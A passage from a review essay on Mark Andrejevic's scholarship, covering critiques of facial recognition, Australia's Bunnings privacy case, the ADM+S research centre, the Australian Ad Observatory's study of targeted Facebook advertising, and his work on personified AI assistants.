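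Other programs infer people's character or feelings by comparing their faces with faces that somebody has labelled, for instance as honest or angry. Identification has a right answer, but a resemblance to faces labelled "honest" may reveal nothing about honesty. Girginova notes that this kind of inference revives physiognomy, the discredited and often racist practice of reading character from faces. In *Facial Recognition Technology*, a 2024 handbook chapter that covers much the same ground as the book, Selwyn, Andrejevic and colleagues report that recruiters have used such software to judge candidates' stress and truthfulness. Their claim that even age cannot be accurately inferred from a face goes too far, since people and programs can both estimate age roughly, but it is a fair warning about inferring character and intentions.

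### Why better accuracy would not remove the harm

Errors in facial recognition have led to false arrests and stopped Uber drivers from working. Even at airports, where lighting is good and passengers cooperate, reported success rates "well in excess" of 99 percent still mean that one passenger in every few hundred is wrongly stopped, according to Selwyn and colleagues. Trials still show that the systems are especially likely to misrecognise women of colour.

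Developers usually respond by training their programs on more varied faces. Selwyn and colleagues think this can't solve the problem, partly because people make subjective choices at every stage of design, and partly because an accurate program can still serve a harmful purpose. Their clearest example is Moscow, which introduced facial recognition cameras to protect visitors to the 2018 World Cup, then used them to enforce COVID-19 quarantine, and eventually used its network of more than 175,000 cameras to identify anti-war protesters. A more accurate program would do more harm there because it would identify more protesters.

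The argument from subjective choices is weaker. Selwyn and colleagues hold that nobody can fix bias because people will always be subjective and societies will always be unequal. But the guards and passport officers whom the software replaces are also subjective and work in the same unequal societies. If a program misidentifies fewer innocent people than they do, it spares some people a false arrest. Their better reply is that software makes existing unfairness more efficient. A city's cameras can apply the same watchlist everywhere, while a prejudiced guard watches one door and forgets most faces. Andrejevic, O'Malley and colleagues (2027), in *Facial Recognition in Everyday Life*, a forthcoming book, likewise turn from bias and accuracy to the loss of anonymity in public.

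### The case for everyday uses

Andrejevic and Selwyn take the benefits of facial recognition seriously. It can help find missing children and identify disaster victims, and aid agencies may welcome it because more than a billion people cannot prove who they are. However, Andrejevic and Selwyn argue that even good uses tend to spread to other purposes, a process they call function creep.

Casinos use facial recognition to turn away gamblers who have asked to be excluded. The same cameras can pick out big spenders at the door, and Selwyn and colleagues imagine a casino that uses the technology to tempt addicts or to charge thirsty winners more for a drink. They also report that police in parts of India took over a check-in system for people in home quarantine and used it to enforce house arrest, and that the British government hired a company that made monitoring devices for vulnerable older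 people to produce watches for migrants charged with crimes. These migrants have to scan their faces up to five times a day.

Selwyn and colleagues connect function creep with the "cascading logic of automation", but in 2019 that phrase described how the volume of data drives automation. The volume of data doesn't explain why the authorities in Moscow kept the cameras and changed their purpose. These cases show that owners of a powerful tool find new uses for it when nobody stops them. This more modest claim makes legal limits on what a tool may be used for look more promising.

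The authors also worry that as more phones and doorbells recognise faces, convenience will weaken resistance and make the technology harder to ban. They take up Chris Gilliard and David Golumbia's idea of "luxury surveillance", in which middle-class buyers pay for tracking devices much like those that authorities impose on poorer people. But they report that more than two dozen American municipalities banned government use of one-to-many recognition in the early 2020s, when many of their residents were already unlocking phones with their faces. People can evidently accept one-to-one matching on their own devices and still oppose a search of everyone in the street.

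### Bans, regulation and the view from outside the West

Andrejevic and Selwyn end the book with three possible paths: letting facial recognition spread, banning it completely, or placing it under strong and open scrutiny. Most of their specific proposals fit the third. Girginova reports that they want to stop facial recognition from "making claims to identify race and gender", open its algorithms to inspection, and keep companies from collecting faces for uses they have not yet thought of. Zucchetti Filho (2023), in *Mark Andrejevic and Neil Selwyn (2022) Facial Recognition*, adds regular tests of bias and accuracy by independent regulators. Selwyn and colleagues think a total ban would be difficult in practice because the technology is already part of so many products and is too profitable for the industry to give up.

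These remedies are milder than Andrejevic and Selwyn's criticism of facial recognition. If the technology is inherently harmful, as they argue in their fifth chapter, a regulator can't make it safe by testing its accuracy. A ban on classifying people by race fits their argument better, because it rules out that use however well the software performs.

Both reviews are largely favourable. Girginova's main reservation is that the book addresses Western readers, even though the Japanese company NEC has long led the market and Shenzhen is the centre of the manufacturing supply chain. She wonders what a more international history would show, and what critical race theory, the study of how laws and institutions sustain racial inequality, could add to the proposals.

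Andrejevic and Selwyn later wrote a chapter, *Balancing Control and Engagement*, with Xin Gu, Gavin Smith and Chris O'Neill for *Automating Governance in China* (2025). It concerns China's "sociotechnical imaginary", the shared vision of the future that a technology is supposed to bring about. It covers Chinese documents on the regulation of facial recognition from 2017 to 2023 and a survey of how far Shanghai residents accept the technology. In *Automating Governance and Data-Driven Scoring in China*, the volume's editors, Yu and Creemers, cite the chapter when they warn against equating widespread cameras with total control. They write that many systems don't work as intended and that much local administration isn't automated.

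Their other examples also concern the human in the loop. Overworked local officials in China have faked records to meet their targets. The same risk exists wherever managers hold individuals responsible for gaps in data, as they do in Avon and Somerset. In Henan province, the officials in the loop abused the system themselves, manipulating people's COVID-19 health codes to stop them from gathering to protest. Yu and Creemers nevertheless regard the local officials the party disciplined as scapegoats for a system the state had designed and promoted.

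### The Bunnings case

Zucchetti Filho, a legal scholar, doubts that privacy law can do all that the book's argument requires. The European Union's data protection rules, for instance, make exceptions for national security, so he thinks mass surveillance may need a different legal solution. A recent Australian case shows another limit of privacy law and some of its strengths.

Between 2018 and 2021 the hardware chain Bunnings used facial recognition in 62 stores to look for people it had linked to violence or theft. In November 2024 Australia's Privacy Commissioner found that this had breached the Privacy Act. According to Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*, the Commissioner found that customers hadn't consented, signs were unclear or missing, staff lacked training, Bunnings had no clear policy on the data, and scanning everyone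 went further than the problem required.

Bunnings asked the Administrative Review Tribunal to review the decision, and the tribunal ruled on 4 February 2026 that the company could rely on exemptions from the duty to obtain consent. According to the law firm Gadens' *Facial recognition technology on trial*, the exemptions applied because Bunnings had evidence of repeated violence, threats and serious theft. The tribunal upheld the findings that Bunnings had not properly notified customers or formally assessed the risks. The regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), welcomed the tribunal's confirmation that even a momentary capture of someone's face counts as collecting personal information.

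To decide whether Bunnings needed consent, the tribunal considered whether facial recognition was suitable for dealing with repeat offenders, whether less intrusive methods were available, and whether the intrusion was proportionate. The store's stock affected the tribunal's decision because a customer can use an axe or a drill as a weapon. According to the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal’s Bunnings decision*, the Commissioner did not appeal but told retailers not to treat the ruling as "a green light".

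Andrejevic and Selwyn would ask what happens to public life when scanning becomes normal. They agree with the tribunal more than one might expect. Selwyn and colleagues also think that consent is the wrong basis for regulation, because people can't meaningfully refuse a scan in places they need to visit. They want limits on what owners may do with the data, and the tribunal approved Bunnings' scans only for fighting retail crime and protecting people in the stores. Bunnings would need a new justification to use the scans to set prices or monitor its staff.

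In December 2026 Bunnings announced that it would extend facial recognition to most of its Australian stores, starting in South Australia in February 2027. If a face matches nobody on its watchlist, Bunnings will delete the image and template within two seconds, according to Information Age's *Bunnings to scan shoppers’ faces across Australia* (2026). This is far from the framelessness described in *Automated Media*, since Bunnings decides in advance which faces matter and discards the rest. It also doesn't learn the names of ordinary customers. But it still checks every customer against a list of suspects, however quickly it deletes their data. John Pane of the campaign group Electronic Frontiers Australia objects that the system treats everyone who walks in as a potential criminal.

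Using the cameras in more stores for the same purpose isn't function creep, and Australians don't seem to be getting used to the technology either. OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces* reports that the share of people who consider facial recognition one of their biggest privacy risks rose from 27 percent in 2023 to 45 percent in 2026. But under the law, each retailer's plans are assessed separately. A tribunal could find every chain's scanning proportionate to the thefts and assaults in its stores without anyone having decided whether people should still be able to shop unscanned. The tribunal's next facial recognition hearings, about the department store chain Kmart, are due in early 2027.

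## Andrejevic's work at ADM+S and his influence there, 2020 to 2026

Monash University lists Andrejevic as one of 18 chief investigators on the grant that funds ADM+S. The Australian Research Council approved A$31.8 million in November 2019 for a seven-year term, which now ends on 26 August 2027, according to its public grant record, *ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society* (2019). UNSW Sydney (2019) reported that universities and outside partners had promised another A$39.3 million in cash and in-kind support. The partners include Google Australia, Volvo, the Australian Red Cross and the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC).

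The centre is based at RMIT University in Melbourne and has groups at eight other universities. QUT's *Australian Research Council officially launches the ARC Centre of Excellence* gives the centre's aim as producing the knowledge and strategies needed for "responsible, ethical, and inclusive" automated decision-making. UNSW Sydney lists four research programs, on people, institutions, data and machines. The centre focuses on transport, social services, health care, and news and media. Andrejevic's largest project there, the Australian Ad Observatory, is part of the work on news and media.

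### Why outsiders can't see targeted advertising

Researchers use the term "dark ads" for advertisements, such as those on Facebook, that reach only the people the system selects and then disappear. A regulator may never learn that such an advertisement existed, whereas anyone who walks past a billboard can photograph it and complain.

Meta, which owns Facebook, has responded to criticism with a searchable Ad Library and a button labelled "Why am I seeing this ad?". Angus, Obeid and colleagues (2024), in *The Australian Ad Observatory Technical and Data Report*, find both inadequate. The button explains one advertisement to one user, who can't tell from it whether her neighbours see the same advertisement. Most of the explanations the project collected mentioned age, gender or location. Others named interests, such as "Pop music" or "Taylor Swift", and the project found 324,868 different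 interest labels. Some combinations of interests may stand in for race or class, which would let an advertiser reach a group without naming it. Many of the gambling advertisements the project collected had since disappeared from the Ad Library.

Andrejevic was working on dark ads before the centre's funding began. He gave a public talk on them in May 2020, and the Automated Society Working Group, which he heads at Monash, ran a pilot study. ADM+S's *News and Media Symposium* (2021) transcribes the Observatory's launch, where he said the group had brought an earlier version of the collection tool to the centre. Accounts of who led the project differ slightly. Monash University's *Australian Ad Observatory Project aims to make Facebook’s ‘dark ads’ publicly accessible* (2021) names only Andrejevic, while QUT's *How does Facebook control the ads you see?* names him together with QUT's Daniel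 Angus. ADM+S's *The Australian Ad Observatory Project* lists him as lead investigator and Angus as one of several chief investigators.

### How the Observatory collected advertisements

A volunteer installs a browser plugin on a computer, agrees to a consent form and answers questions about education, languages, employment, income and party preference. As the volunteer scrolls through Facebook, the plugin checks each post for the word "Sponsored", which Facebook attaches to advertisements. It ignores posts from friends and public pages. When it finds an advertisement, it copies the text and pictures, along with Facebook's stated reasons for showing it. Volunteers can review everything they have donated.

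Other software then reads any words in the pictures and recognises logos, so researchers can search for a brand or a political party. Their database also shows when each advertisement appeared and what kind of person saw it.

Facebook disguises the "Sponsored" label to defeat ad blockers, and each change to the label could stop the plugin from detecting advertisements until the developers updated it. Collection dropped in July 2022 and had gaps in September and October. About a third of the people who signed up never donated an advertisement, apparently because Facebook gave them a different version of its page, for reasons the researchers could not discover.

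In 2022 the plugin recorded 728,925 sightings of 279,450 different advertisements. ADM+S reports a total of 328,107 advertisements from 1,909 participants for the first phase, which ended in March 2024. Its *Findings from the largest collection of online targeted advertisements revealed* (2024) gives a higher figure of 357,849 advertisements from more than 2,000 people.

One of the project's statistics is too high. Angus and colleagues, who include Andrejevic, conclude that the same user sees an advertisement six times on average, but 728,925 sightings of 279,450 advertisements make only 2.6 sightings each, across all users. The figure of six comes from a calculation that grouped advertisements by advertiser. It means that people who saw any advertisement from a given advertiser saw that advertiser's advertisements about six times, perhaps in different versions.

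The volunteers were also more educated and more left-leaning than other Australians, and many had heard of the project through the ABC. Women under 45 were under-represented and men over 55 over-represented compared with Facebook's Australian users. The plugin missed everything people saw on their phones. One participant donated 25,788 advertisements, about 3.5 percent of the year's sightings.

### What the Observatory found

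One sighting is enough to prove that Facebook showed an illegal advertisement, so a skewed sample matters little for that question. Andrejevic worked on the gambling study with Robbie Fordyce and César Albarrán-Torres. They used government registers to search for licensed companies by name, and searched for other operators by keyword because illegal operators change their names or imitate legal ones. With the ABC, they found four advertisements for Bitstarz, an offshore casino that is not allowed to operate or advertise in Australia. The pictures included Australian flags, and the data showed that Facebook had identified the viewer as being in Australia.

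Andrejevic and Christopher O'Neill studied scams, many of which promote fake cryptocurrency investments. The project identified more than 100 unlawful advertisements with doctored pictures of celebrities, some of which showed police leading them away in handcuffs. Angus and colleagues note that these advertisements hint at forbidden knowledge the celebrity has let slip, much as sensational headlines do, and seldom use a plain endorsement.

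The project's first major use, before the 2022 federal election, had the clearest consequences. The logo software picked out an advertisement with three parties' logos that didn't properly disclose who was behind it. ABC journalists traced the website it promoted to a candidate for One Nation, a right-wing populist party. The party withdrew its endorsement, and the electoral commission investigated.

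Claims about targeting are harder to establish. ADM+S reports that women received a disproportionate share of advertisements for "buy now, pay later" loans, and men a disproportionate share of those for credit cards. These findings don't show who chose the audience. A lender may have asked for women, or Facebook's software may have learned that women were more likely to click. The difference matters legally because Australian lenders must define a target market for their products. Angus and colleagues planned to compare that market with the people who actually saw the advertisements.

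ADM+S also reports that alcohol companies use Facebook's system to reach high-risk drinkers more often, although its release doesn't explain how the researchers identified these drinkers. Angus and colleagues describe a plausible mechanism in which the system shows advertisements to the people most likely to click and buy, and heavy drinkers' past behaviour makes them good candidates. This can happen without anyone at the company deciding to target them, and without software that has a concept of addiction. It is a better example of what Andrejevic calls operationalism than most of the examples in *Automated Media*, because the harm follows from the system doing exactly what advertisers pay for.

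### A project that departs from the theory

The Observatory also had more data than its staff could read, so its work offers a small test of the "cascading logic of automation". For a study of environmental claims, a keyword search returned 19,707 advertisements. The team lacked the time and resources to check them all, so it concentrated on the biggest advertisers, who accounted for 70 percent of the sightings, and checked their advertisements by hand. One researcher removed irrelevant material and another verified the decisions. About a fifth of the sightings they checked had nothing to do with the environment. Automated collection did lead to automated sorting, as Andrejevic predicts, but the researchers dealt with the lack of time by checking fewer advertisements, and they made the final judgements themselves.

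The project's researchers also decided in advance to collect sponsored posts, asked for consent and ignored the rest of the page, so the project is far from frameless. *Automated Media* gives readers little reason to expect that a large collection of data can have such a narrow purpose.

The Observatory also puts the book's politics into practice. People can't argue about an advertisement that only one of them has seen, so the project collected these advertisements into a common record that journalists, regulators and consumer groups could discuss. But most of its case studies concern particular kinds of harmful or unlawful content. Facebook could remove every scam and every illegal casino and still profile its users exactly as before. Andrejevic's deeper objection is to the monitoring used to decide who receives an advertisement, which a law against misleading claims doesn't address.

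The researchers came closer to that objection when they began to study sequences of advertisements. ADM+S describes advertisements as "tuned" to people's identities and daily rhythms. Suppose someone with a drinking problem sees a beer advertisement at five each Friday, a home delivery offer at eight and a discount the next morning. Each could be lawful, and a regulator who inspected them one at a time would miss the pattern.

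### Search, retail and the next advertising project

In 2023 Andrejevic joined a ten-month project, led by Axel Bruns, on how much major services personalise search results. In *Automated Media*, he had doubted that people online see a narrower range of material than before. Finding that people with opposite politics get nearly the same results would support this doubt, but it wouldn't show whether they want to understand each other. A study of Australians' media use and civic attitudes, which he led with Zala Volcic from December 2022 to November 2026, is better suited to examining that.

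Andrejevic and Aneta Podkalicka also wrote *Workers in transition: automating retail*, a 12-page commissioned report that Monash published in May 2025. It shares its name with an international project on automation at work that both took part in from 2020 to 2025. Monash lists that project separately from the ADM+S grant, so the report is weak evidence of what Andrejevic did for the centre.

Advertising remains Andrejevic's main subject. A second phase of the Observatory covers phones, as well as advertisements partly generated by software. ADM+S's *Australian Ad Observatory* explains that advertising revenue pays for the automated models that platforms use to select and produce what people see. Andrejevic is also an investigator on a project about Australians' experience of automated advertising, led by Nicholas Carah, who studied alcohol advertising for the Observatory's first phase. The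 project runs from December 2025 to November 2028, ending more than a year after the centre's own funding does.

Generated advertising threatens the Observatory's method of counting "unique ads", which makes sense when a company produces a limited number of ads and shows each to many people. If software writes a new version for every viewer, nearly every ad recorded will be unique, and researchers will need to compare what the versions have in common.

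### From personalised media to artificial persons

In May 2025 Andrejevic and Volcic published "Automated Parasociality" in the journal *Television & New Media*. The subtitle, "From Personalization to Personification", names two ways of tailoring media to a person. For example, a personalised online shop puts running shoes at the top of the page because a customer has searched for marathon times. In a personified shop, a named assistant asks how her knee is and later mentions that a softer shoe might help.

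The word "parasocial" comes from the study of television, the field where Andrejevic began. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced it in 1956 for the sense of friendship that viewers develop with a performer who doesn't know they exist. In the original sense, a parasocial relation is one-sided, and the performer controls it while the viewer imagines taking part. In *Ghosting the Machine*, Banks (2026) objects to the common use of the word for relations with chatbots. Banks thinks people now use it so loosely that it means little more than "unreal".

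Banks is right that a conversation with a chatbot differs from watching a presenter, because the chatbot replies and the user can change the subject or correct it. But the relationship between the user and the company is still partly one-sided. The company decides what the assistant remembers, how warm it sounds and whose products it recommends, and the user may know none of this. Even if "parasocial" is the wrong word for the exchange, it may still draw attention to a real inequality between the user and the company.

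Personification also challenges Andrejevic's 2019 account. Environmentality bypasses people's reasons, whereas an assistant that recommends a shoe offers a reason, which the customer can dispute. If more automated media work through conversation, the theory will have to account for persuasion, which it had largely set aside. Andrejevic's idea of the subject fits the assistant better than environmentality does. The assistant seems to care about the customer's knee, but on his view it has no desires. The company wants to sell shoes, and the assistant's friendly manner hides this.

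Outsiders would find such a system even harder to inspect than dark ads. Facebook labels its advertisements, so the Observatory could collect them without collecting private posts. A recommendation in the middle of a conversation makes sense only alongside what the user said, so a plugin that captured it would have to capture that too, including private details about health or money. Researchers could instead talk to the assistant through test accounts, but these would have no long history for it to draw on. Andrejevic's worry that correcting automated systems requires more monitoring therefore applies to his own field of research.

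### Evidence of influence at the centre

The Observatory is the best evidence that Andrejevic influenced ADM+S. His group supplied the pilot and the early tool, and the project grew to include researchers from universities across Australia. The project also connects his research to the centre's policy work, because its outputs include a June 2024 submission from the centre to a government study of how to limit the marketing of unhealthy food to children.

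His theory may not have spread in the same way. A consumer group can want illegal gambling advertisements removed without believing that automation displaces political judgement. The Observatory built its tool on earlier work at New York University and the news organisation ProPublica. Its idea of tuning resembles environmentality, since both concern an environment that adjusts to the people in it, but Angus and colleagues cite Lyons and others for the idea of tuning. Andrejevic's shared authorship shows that he took part in the work, but not which ideas came from him.

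The centre's description of its purpose shows no sign of Andrejevic's influence. UNSW Sydney used the words "ethically, inclusively and responsibly" when it announced the grant in 2019, and ADM+S used nearly the same words in 2024. ADM+S also said in 2024 that it aimed to reduce the risks of automation and "improve outcomes and efficiencies" in its four focus areas. Neither statement contains his distinctive terms, such as operationalism or framelessness.

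They are also in tension with his argument. Suppose a welfare agency uses a program to find people it has overpaid, and the program wrongly flags many others. Researchers who want responsible automation might make the program more accurate, add explanations of its results and give people an easy way to appeal. These changes would help the people it flags. Andrejevic is concerned that the improved program may need more information about everyone on benefits, and that its success may end the discussion of whether the agency should monitor them so closely. The two positions are compatible if "responsible" can sometimes mean deciding not to automate, but not if the centre treats automation as settled and asks only how to do it well. The centre doesn't specify in its published aims which it intends.

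The centre's 18 chief investigators do not share a single theory, so Andrejevic's cannot be central to one. Legal scholars such as Christine Parker and Kimberlee Weatherall study what the law requires of platforms, and the computer scientist Christopher Leckie works with them on the Observatory. Ethnographers such as Sarah Pink study how people live with technologies in everyday life. Western Sydney University describes research on how automated decisions enter the lives of communities outside the dominant culture, and on those communities' norms of privacy and personhood. None of this work depends on Andrejevic's account of judgement, although some of it may be consistent with it.

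Even at Monash, some research starts from other theories. The PhD student Rayane El Masri, whose podcast series ADM+S publishes, applies the political theorist Joan Tronto's ethics of care to the value alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems act on human values. El Masri asks whose values shape these systems, a question close to Andrejevic's about who owns them. But El Masri is looking for a better way to align generative AI, and Andrejevic distrusts such improvements when they leave ownership and monitoring unchanged.
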